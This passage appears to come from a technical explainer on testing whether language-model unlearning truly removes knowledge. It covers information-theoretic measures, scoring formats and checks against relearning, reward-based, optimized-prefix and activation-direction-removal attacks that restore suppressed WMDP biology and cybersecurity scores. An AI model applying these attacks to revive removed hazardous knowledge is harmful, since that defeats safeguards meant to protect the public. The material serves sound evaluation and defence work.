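This measures part of the length of a message between two people who have identical copies of the model and the same list of questions. One also has the answers and sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so answers the model gives lower probability take more bits. Both copies train on each answer before the next one arrives. The losses $\ell_i$ add up to the length of the whole message. Subtracting $nL_{\text{test}}$ removes the bits it would still take to send the same number of new answers using the trained model. The remainder is the part of the message that made the model better at predicting answers in general.

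Here are three invented cases with four-option questions:

| | Eliciting hidden facts | Memorizing unrelated facts | Learning a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss before training on each | 2 bits for the first five, then 0.2 | 2 bits throughout | Falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 |
| Final test loss | 0.2 bits | 2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| EDL | 9 bits | 0 bits | About 900 bits |
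| Total saving on 500 unseen questions | 900 bits | 0 bits | 900 bits |

In the elicitation case, the loss on each of the first five examples is 1.8 bits above the final test loss, so the model absorbs 9 bits. Sending all 100 training answers would take only 29 bits. Yet training lowers the loss on each of the 500 unseen answers by 1.8 bits, or 900 bits in total. If the facts are independent, the training answers contain no information about the unseen ones. The weights must already have held that information, and training only made the model use it.

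When a model trains on random facts it has never seen, learning some of them does not help it predict the others. It may eventually answer all 100 training questions correctly, but its loss on unseen questions stays at 2 bits. EDL does not count this kind of memorization, so it is useful to a tester who worries about re-teaching.

Learning a skill such as multiplication saves as much on the unseen questions as eliciting hidden facts does, but the model has to absorb about a hundred times as much information from the training data. A large saving on unseen questions is therefore not enough to show retention. Even a large saving with a small EDL is not enough, because a few bits can reveal a simple rule. If the right option were always the longest, a model that had never seen the data might learn to answer every question from five examples. The facts used for retraining must also be independent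 of the facts tested, as they are when Deeb and Roger retrain on one part of the forget set and test on the other.

A low EDL is also ambiguous because EDL is zero both for a model that learns nothing useful and for one that answers well from the start. If unlearning blocked every fact separately, each training example might unlock only its own fact. The unseen questions would then stay at 2 bits and EDL would be zero, as for a model that never had the facts. Unlearning can also inflate EDL, because a model trained to avoid the right answers uses many bits on the first few examples to stop avoiding them. As in any comparison of log-loss, the tester should rescale the model's confidence first, and should report the individual losses along with the total.

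For the random birth years, the message length alone is a useful test. A model without information about the forget set needs at least 6.64 bits per person on average, or 664 bits for the list of a hundred. Suppose the unlearned model needs 7 bits for each of the first five people and 1 bit for each of the other 95, for a total of 130 bits. The 534-bit reduction must come from information in its weights. Although the tester trains the model on the entire forget set, the test doesn't count what this teaches it, because each year is scored before the model trains on it.

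### What the toy models show

Donoway and colleagues describe a simplified case in which the training labels are random. The expected EDL is then zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new questions. A tester can use this as a check by shuffling the training answers and repeating the attack. If the EDL stays high, the model is learning something other than the link between questions and answers.

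Learning the answer format can create a misleading burst of absorbed information at the start of training. A model that has to write "The answer is" before every answer learns the phrase within a few examples, and every token of the phrase counts toward the total. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Training for too long on a small set may make a model worse at new questions, which can push EDL below zero.

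In another toy case, a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and a single example rules out all but one of them. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls by 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the example's label is a yes or no, which has at most one bit of entropy.

A lucky example can reveal many bits about the rule, but a yes-or-no label reveals at most one bit on average. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicted "yes", the learner gave "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, and seeing it provides 10 bits. If half the rules predicted "yes", that answer provides one bit and leaves 512 rules. The average is limited because the mutual information between the label and the rule can't exceed the entropy of either, and a yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy.

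Elicitation needs few examples because training only has to select among a few behaviors the model already has. An unlearned model might have two ways of responding to biology questions, one that uses its knowledge and one that suppresses it. Selecting between them takes about one bit of information, even if the knowledge amounts to thousands of bits.

### Experiments with elicitation and teaching

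*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to trained language models. When a capability was already present, a few bits from a single example were often enough for the model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues also summarize experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the training set grew, the information absorbed per token fell steadily when training elicited an existing capability, but rose at first when training taught a new one. The elicitation case above follows the first pattern, since 9 bits is 0.9 bits per example for a training set of ten and 0.09 for a set of a hundred.

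One of these experiments comes close to testing retention, because the researchers controlled what the model already knew. They trained it in a skill, such as multiplication written in one notation, and then trained it on a related task. The earlier training reduced the information needed to learn the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure can detect a capability that earlier training put into the weights.

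None of the experiments in that summary used an unlearned model. Suppressed knowledge may behave differently from a skill that the model hasn't used yet, especially if unlearning has damaged the model or hidden each fact separately. A tester using EDL on an unlearned model should therefore run the same training on a matched control and compare the two models' losses on unseen questions.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the attack in another way, by restricting how many of the model's parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Changing so few parameters limits how much information about the answers the attack can add. Ten 16-bit parameters hold 160 bits, which could raise a guesser's score on the biology questions to about 44%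 at most, by the formula for imperfect answer keys in the previous section. A hundred parameters hold 1,600 bits, enough in principle for about 87%.

If training ten parameters brought an unlearned model's score back to 62%, answers stored in those parameters couldn't explain the recovery, even if the training data contained every answer. This argument works only if the parameters are chosen at random rather than for their effect on the score, and a matched control would still be necessary.

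### Reweighting answers that the model can already give

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line between eliciting and teaching differently. They start from the answers that a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and further training, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes some of those answers more likely, and creates one if it brings new answers within reach. By this standard, training on solved examples and training by reward can each elicit or create a capability, depending on whether the answers were already within the model's reach.

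Their mathematics borrows the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In training by reward, a high reward plays the part of low energy, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The best balance gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^5$, or about 148:

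| Probability of "1953" before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% |

The formula explains why a rare answer can suddenly become common, while an answer the model almost never gives stays rare. But it assumes that training reaches its ideal result and keeps the model close to the starting model. Real training may fall short of that result or move the model further from where it started. Li and Liu also acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct estimate, because it depends on the model, the sampling method and the number of attempts the tester allows.

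For unlearning, the larger limit is that how often a model gives an answer doesn't necessarily show whether it knows the answer. A model never exposed to any information about Varnholt gives her birth year 1% of the time by guessing, and training by reward can raise that to 60%. Under Li and Liu's definition, this is elicitation. An unlearned model that still has the year in its weights, behind a strong block, might give it once in a million tries, and bringing it back would then count as creating a capability.

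### Training by reward alone

In training by reward, the tester never shows the model a right answer. The model samples several answers to a question, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Such an attack may still re-teach the model, because the checker's decisions give it information about which answers are right.

A small experiment in 2026 tested an attack on LUNAR, an unlearning method that retrains a single matrix in the model so that it answers questions about the forget set with replies like "I don't know". The model was Llama 2 7B, and the forget set was facts from invented legal contracts. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the correct one. Before the attack, the unlearned model answered about 5% of the questions correctly on one try and about 30% within sixteen tries. After five passes of reinforcement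 learning, it answered 60% correctly on one try.

The checker had every answer, though, and its verdicts reveal them. If a hundred birth years are equally likely, accepting a guess supplies the full 6.64 bits needed to identify the year, while rejecting one rules out a single year and supplies about 0.014 bits. Suppose a model that has never seen the answers makes 16 guesses about each person in each of five passes, for a total of 80. If it guesses at random every time, it has a 55% chance of hitting the right year at least once. If it never repeats a rejected year, the chance is 80%. Once the checker accepts a year, training can make the model repeat it. A model that started with no information could therefore finish with more than half the birth years right, much like the LUNAR model.

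Details of an invented contract are probably harder to guess than a year, so the same calculation doesn't explain the 60%. But a checker that measures overlap in wording can accept a partly right answer, so a model could start by guessing and improve toward the full answer. The experiment didn't include a model that had never been exposed to the details, so it doesn't show how far a model could get this way.

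The initial scores contain some evidence about the source. If every question had a 5% chance of a right answer on each try, sixteen tries would succeed on 56% of the questions. They succeeded on only 30%, so the right answers were concentrated in a smaller group of questions. The final score was twice that, so training also recovered answers that hadn't appeared in the first sixteen samples. Success on some questions may have weakened the block on all of them, or the model may have later produced right answers to the other questions by chance, which the checker then reinforced.

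Held-out facts can separate these explanations. The tester rewards answers about only 80 people's birth years and scores the model on the other 20, about whom the checker's verdicts give no information. To test on the rewarded questions, the tester has to run the attack on a matched control with the same checker and effort. A damaged control may start out refusing every question. It would then have no accepted answers to learn from, so its low score would be weak evidence of how much a model can learn from the checker.

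The result of another attack in the same experiment makes retention much more likely in this case. The attack removed the average difference between the model's activations on questions it refused and questions it answered, at the layer LUNAR had changed. This raised the score on one try from about 5% to 45%. The attack used neither a checker nor the original model, and it removed the same direction for every question, so it is hard to see how it could have supplied the contracts' details.

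## Gains that come from answer format or general repair

An attack can also raise a model's score without supplying the tested facts or uncovering hidden ones, because the score depends on more than knowledge of the forget set. For example, the attack may only teach a damaged model to answer with a letter from A to D again.

On four-option questions about random birth years, repairing a model's answer format or general abilities can raise its accuracy only to chance, which is 25%. On questions about real subjects, it can raise accuracy further. On the WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still got about 40%, and always picking the longest option gets 46%. An attack that only restores a damaged model's general biology knowledge or test-taking skills could therefore add 15 or 20 points without recovering any removed facts.

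### Letters, answer texts and free answers

A tester can score the same question in several ways. For example, a question about Varnholt's birth year might have the options 1948, 1953, 1961 and 1977.

*Letter scoring* shows the model the question and its options, then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable of the four counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. Feng and colleagues also use a stricter version, in which the right letter has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

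*Text scoring*, as they define it, shows the question without the options and compares the probabilities of the four answers themselves. Long answers are less probable than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so the tester averages over the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a\mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is one of the answers and $|a|$ is its length in tokens. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer and the tester checks whether it is right.

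An unlearned model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. It might assign B the highest probability of the answer letters, but assign "1961" a higher probability than "1953" after Varnholt's name because unlearning lowered the probability of "1953". It might reply that it doesn't know when asked to write an answer. Chance accuracy also differs between formats, so the same percentage can mean guessing in one format and a lot of knowledge in another.

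### Recovery in one format only

With a prefix fitted to it by search, an RMU model scored 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions when answering by letter, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked its open-ended answers. Similarly, after further training, letter scores tended to return to the original model's level but text scores did not, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

The 26.3% is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues say it comes from open-ended answers, but they also call the task "maximum text generation", which sounds like text scoring. If the model was choosing among four texts, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. If it was writing its own answers, guessing would have scored close to zero, so 26.3% is good evidence of knowledge. They report that the prefix improved this score very little, so in either case the prefix mostly helped the model choose answer letters.

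Feng and colleagues suspect that letter scores overstate what the model knows. Results from the filtered models give this some support, since one attack raised their multiple-choice scores but failed when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options. Test-taking skill probably doesn't explain the whole letter score, though. Even if it accounts for everything up to 46%, about 8 points of the score with the prefix, or 100 questions, remain unexplained.

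The gap could also arise because open-ended scoring misses answers that a model can pick from a list but not produce. Some exam questions, such as "Which of these statements is true?", make no sense without their options. But the original model did better than the retrained models under text scoring, so the format can't be the only obstacle. NPO trains a model to make unwanted text less probable, which may suppress the answer's wording while leaving enough information to choose the right letter.

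The right score to use depends on the claim being tested. A model that can only pick letters on a multiple-choice test is of little use to someone who wants written instructions. But if a developer claims to have removed a person's data, and the model picks the right option more often than a matched control does after the same attack, the claim is false even if the model writes badly.

Jang and colleagues found no sign that unlearned models generally hide knowledge by changing how they format an answer. Across three model families, the accuracy of the models' written answers correlated strongly with an accuracy calculated from their logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. This makes it unlikely that many models rank the right letter first and then write something else. But both measures concern the choice of a letter, not whether the models could give the answer without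 seeing the options. Feng and colleagues found the gap in that second setting, so the two findings need not conflict.

The format of the training data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues used NPO to unlearn multiple-choice biology questions in one model and RMU to unlearn ordinary biology text in another. They then trained one copy of each model on retain-set questions and another on retain-set text. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the training and unlearning formats matched. They call this evidence of information injection, but the result doesn't show whether the training supplied any answers. A simpler explanation is that matching data changes the same parts of the model that unlearning changed. A tester who tries only one format may stop too early and wrongly report that the knowledge is gone.

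Even the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the answer format. For the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject, Feng and colleagues searched for a short string that would make the model produce the right answer. When the right letter only had to rank above the other three, the search succeeded slightly less often on the RMU and NPO models than on the original. When it had to rank above the whole vocabulary, the gap was much larger for both. When the model had to write the answer, the search succeeded less often on RMU but more often on NPO than on the original.

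That last result partly reflects how easily a string can steer the model, because the search used the right answer as its target. It doesn't mean that NPO added knowledge. By another measure from the same test, the NPO model was harder to attack, with a median compression ratio of 1.58 on biology compared with 2.50 for the original.

### Repairing a damaged model

The NPO models also did worse than the original at choosing answer letters on chemistry questions, although they had not been trained to forget chemistry. This kind of damage can be much worse. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent quickly drove a model's general performance to zero.

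Further training can mend some of this damage and raise the forget-set score along with everything else. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for this by measuring accuracy on three groups of questions. The forget group contains the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The adjacent group covers related subjects that the model should keep, namely college biology, virology and computer security, and the general group is the rest of MMLU. Their attack trained each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes. Here are three of the results, with biology and cybersecurity averaged:

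| Model | Questions | Original | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | Forget | 54.6% | 24.5% | 41.0% |
| | General | 60.4% | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | Forget | 57.0% | 29.4% | 56.8% |
| | General | 65.7% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | Forget | 57.0% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| | General | 65.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

On Zephyr, forget-set accuracy rose by 16.5 points, but general accuracy rose by 28. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the attack mainly repaired a collapsed model, which happened with no other model they attacked. The RMU model shows *targeted recovery*, in which forget-set accuracy rises while general accuracy stays the same.

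Because the attack also repaired general ability, Zephyr's gain is weak evidence that it retained the hazardous knowledge. The repair doesn't show that the knowledge was gone either, since a model that still holds every fact but can no longer understand questions will also improve once training repairs it. The attack restored about 83% of the general accuracy that Zephyr had lost and 55% of the forget-set accuracy. Unlearning may have removed some of the hazardous knowledge, or the attack may not have fully uncovered it. The final score of 41% is also close to what the filtered models got on biology, so a repaired model with no hazardous knowledge might plausibly reach it. A matched control would show whether it does.

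The RMU result is much stronger, though flat general accuracy doesn't exclude every kind of repair. On the adjacent biology questions, the same model fell from 77.5% to 60% during unlearning and returned to 77.5% after the attack. On computer security, it fell from 75% to 50% and returned to 75%. The attack repaired damage close to the forget set that didn't show up in general accuracy. These tests are small (the score increments suggest about 40 biology questions and 20 computer security questions), but other methods showed the same pattern. A tester should report adjacent accuracy as well as general accuracy.

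The 50 documents could also have supplied answers, since they came from the forget set. Three other methods had barely changed the model, so they provide a rough check. Under the same attack, their forget-set scores rose by less than one point, although these models still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. If the documents had contained many of the missing answers, those scores should have risen more. The questions these models got wrong may be harder than average, but the documents still probably don't explain RMU's 27-point gain.

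### Collapse that looks like resistance

The last model in the table regained nothing on the forget set, but its general accuracy shows that it was still broken after the attack. Its forget-set score alone is therefore not good evidence that gradient ascent removed the knowledge securely.

TRIAGE can warn of this before anyone runs an attack. For each weight $\theta_i$, it measures how strongly the model's loss $L$ on some text responds to a small change in that weight, and averages the square over a collection of texts $C$:

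$$F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

It then calculates how much these sensitivities changed during unlearning, as a percentage of their original size. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.1% on forget text, 6.0% on adjacent text and 0.2% on general text from Wikipedia. For gradient ascent, the changes were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. Ataee and Triantafillou call an unlearned model "globally destructive" if the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two changes.

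On this Llama model, the attack restored at most 1.2 points of forget-set accuracy to the globally destructive models. The five models with large changes on forget text and small changes on general text regained 6 to 30 points. But the measure can't predict whether training will repair a collapsed model, since the Zephyr model that recovered was also in the globally destructive class. It also doesn't measure knowledge, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, because removing a fact and suppressing it could cause the same change in sensitivity.

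### Biology scores after training on mathematics

The small replication on Llama 3 8B that tested direction removal also trained its unlearned models on grade-school mathematics problems. These can't have supplied any biology, yet the letter scores on WMDP biology rose sharply:

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
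| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

RMU again shows targeted recovery, since its biology score came close to the original model's 73.2% while its MMLU score fell slightly. With gradient difference, both scores rose by almost 30 points, so general repair probably explains much of the gain. It perhaps does not explain all of it, because 54.1% is 8 points above the score from picking the longest option.

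The NPO model's biology score nearly doubled, but the model produced incoherent text when asked to write. Letter scoring doesn't reveal this incoherence because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. A score of 49.3% on more than a thousand questions is too high to be luck, though a preference for longer options could nearly explain it. That preference is a weaker explanation for the 56.4% the model scored after direction removal, so its weights may still contain some biology knowledge that it can't express in writing.

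The researcher who ran the replication also read a small sample of the RMU model's explanations after direction removal. Of the cases where the answer had changed, 40% had an explanation that supported the correct choice, 23% had the correct letter but no supporting text, and 37% had an explanation that contradicted the choice or made no sense. Where the model had been right all along, the figures were 63%, 0% and 37%.

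Contradictions were equally common in both groups and more common than in the original model (about 7%), so they probably reflect damage from unlearning. The unsupported letters appeared only among the changed answers, which suggests that some of the recovered score came from better letter choices and not from usable knowledge. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how much.

### Four checks

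**Unrelated facts in the same format.** The tester trains a copy of the unlearned model on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, then asks it about birth years. A rise to 25%, which is chance with four options, means the training restored the answer format. A clear rise above 25% means the weights held some of the years, because the questions about capitals can't have supplied them. If the score rises only after training on other people's birth years, the model may need a cue from the subject, or the training may contain information about the tested years. In a related comparison, Xu and colleagues took a model unlearned with gradient ascent and retrained it on forget, retain and unrelated data. For real subjects, the tester should compare the gain with that of a matched control.

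**Shuffled answer positions.** The tester asks each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%. If the tester counts a question only when all four answers are right, independent guessing scores 0.4%. Shuffling is especially useful for testing optimized inputs, because a prefix that encodes "C" for a particular question stops working when the right answer moves to A, while a model that has retained the answer will still pick it. Shuffling doesn't remove the advantage of preferring the longest option, so the tester also has to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

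Feng and colleagues recommend a "cross-format leakage matrix", a table of what the model reveals in each format. The tester should include the original model and the matched control for each format. If the unlearned model beats the control when scored by answer letter, by answer text and in free answers, format can't explain the result. If it beats the control only by letter, and the advantage remains after the options are shuffled, it may recognize the answers without being able to produce them. If it beats the control only in free answers, the model still has the knowledge and unlearning has only broken its use of letters, so a multiple-choice test would have passed it by mistake.

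**General accuracy before and after the attack.** This check is useful when an attack fails as well as when it succeeds:

| Forget-set score | General accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays flat | Targeted recovery, if the attack supplied no answers |
| Rises | Rises | Repair, possibly together with recovery |
| Stays low | Stays normal | The facts are gone or the attack was too weak |
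| Stays low | Falls, or stays near chance | The model is too damaged to judge |

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) has examples of the last two rows. It repeats one relearning attack with five optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), and the attack worked with only two of them. Plain gradient descent restored nothing in any model. Adafactor wrecked the general performance of every model, including a control trained only on the retain set. A tester who had used either one and reported only the forget-set scores could have concluded that every unlearning method resisted the attack.
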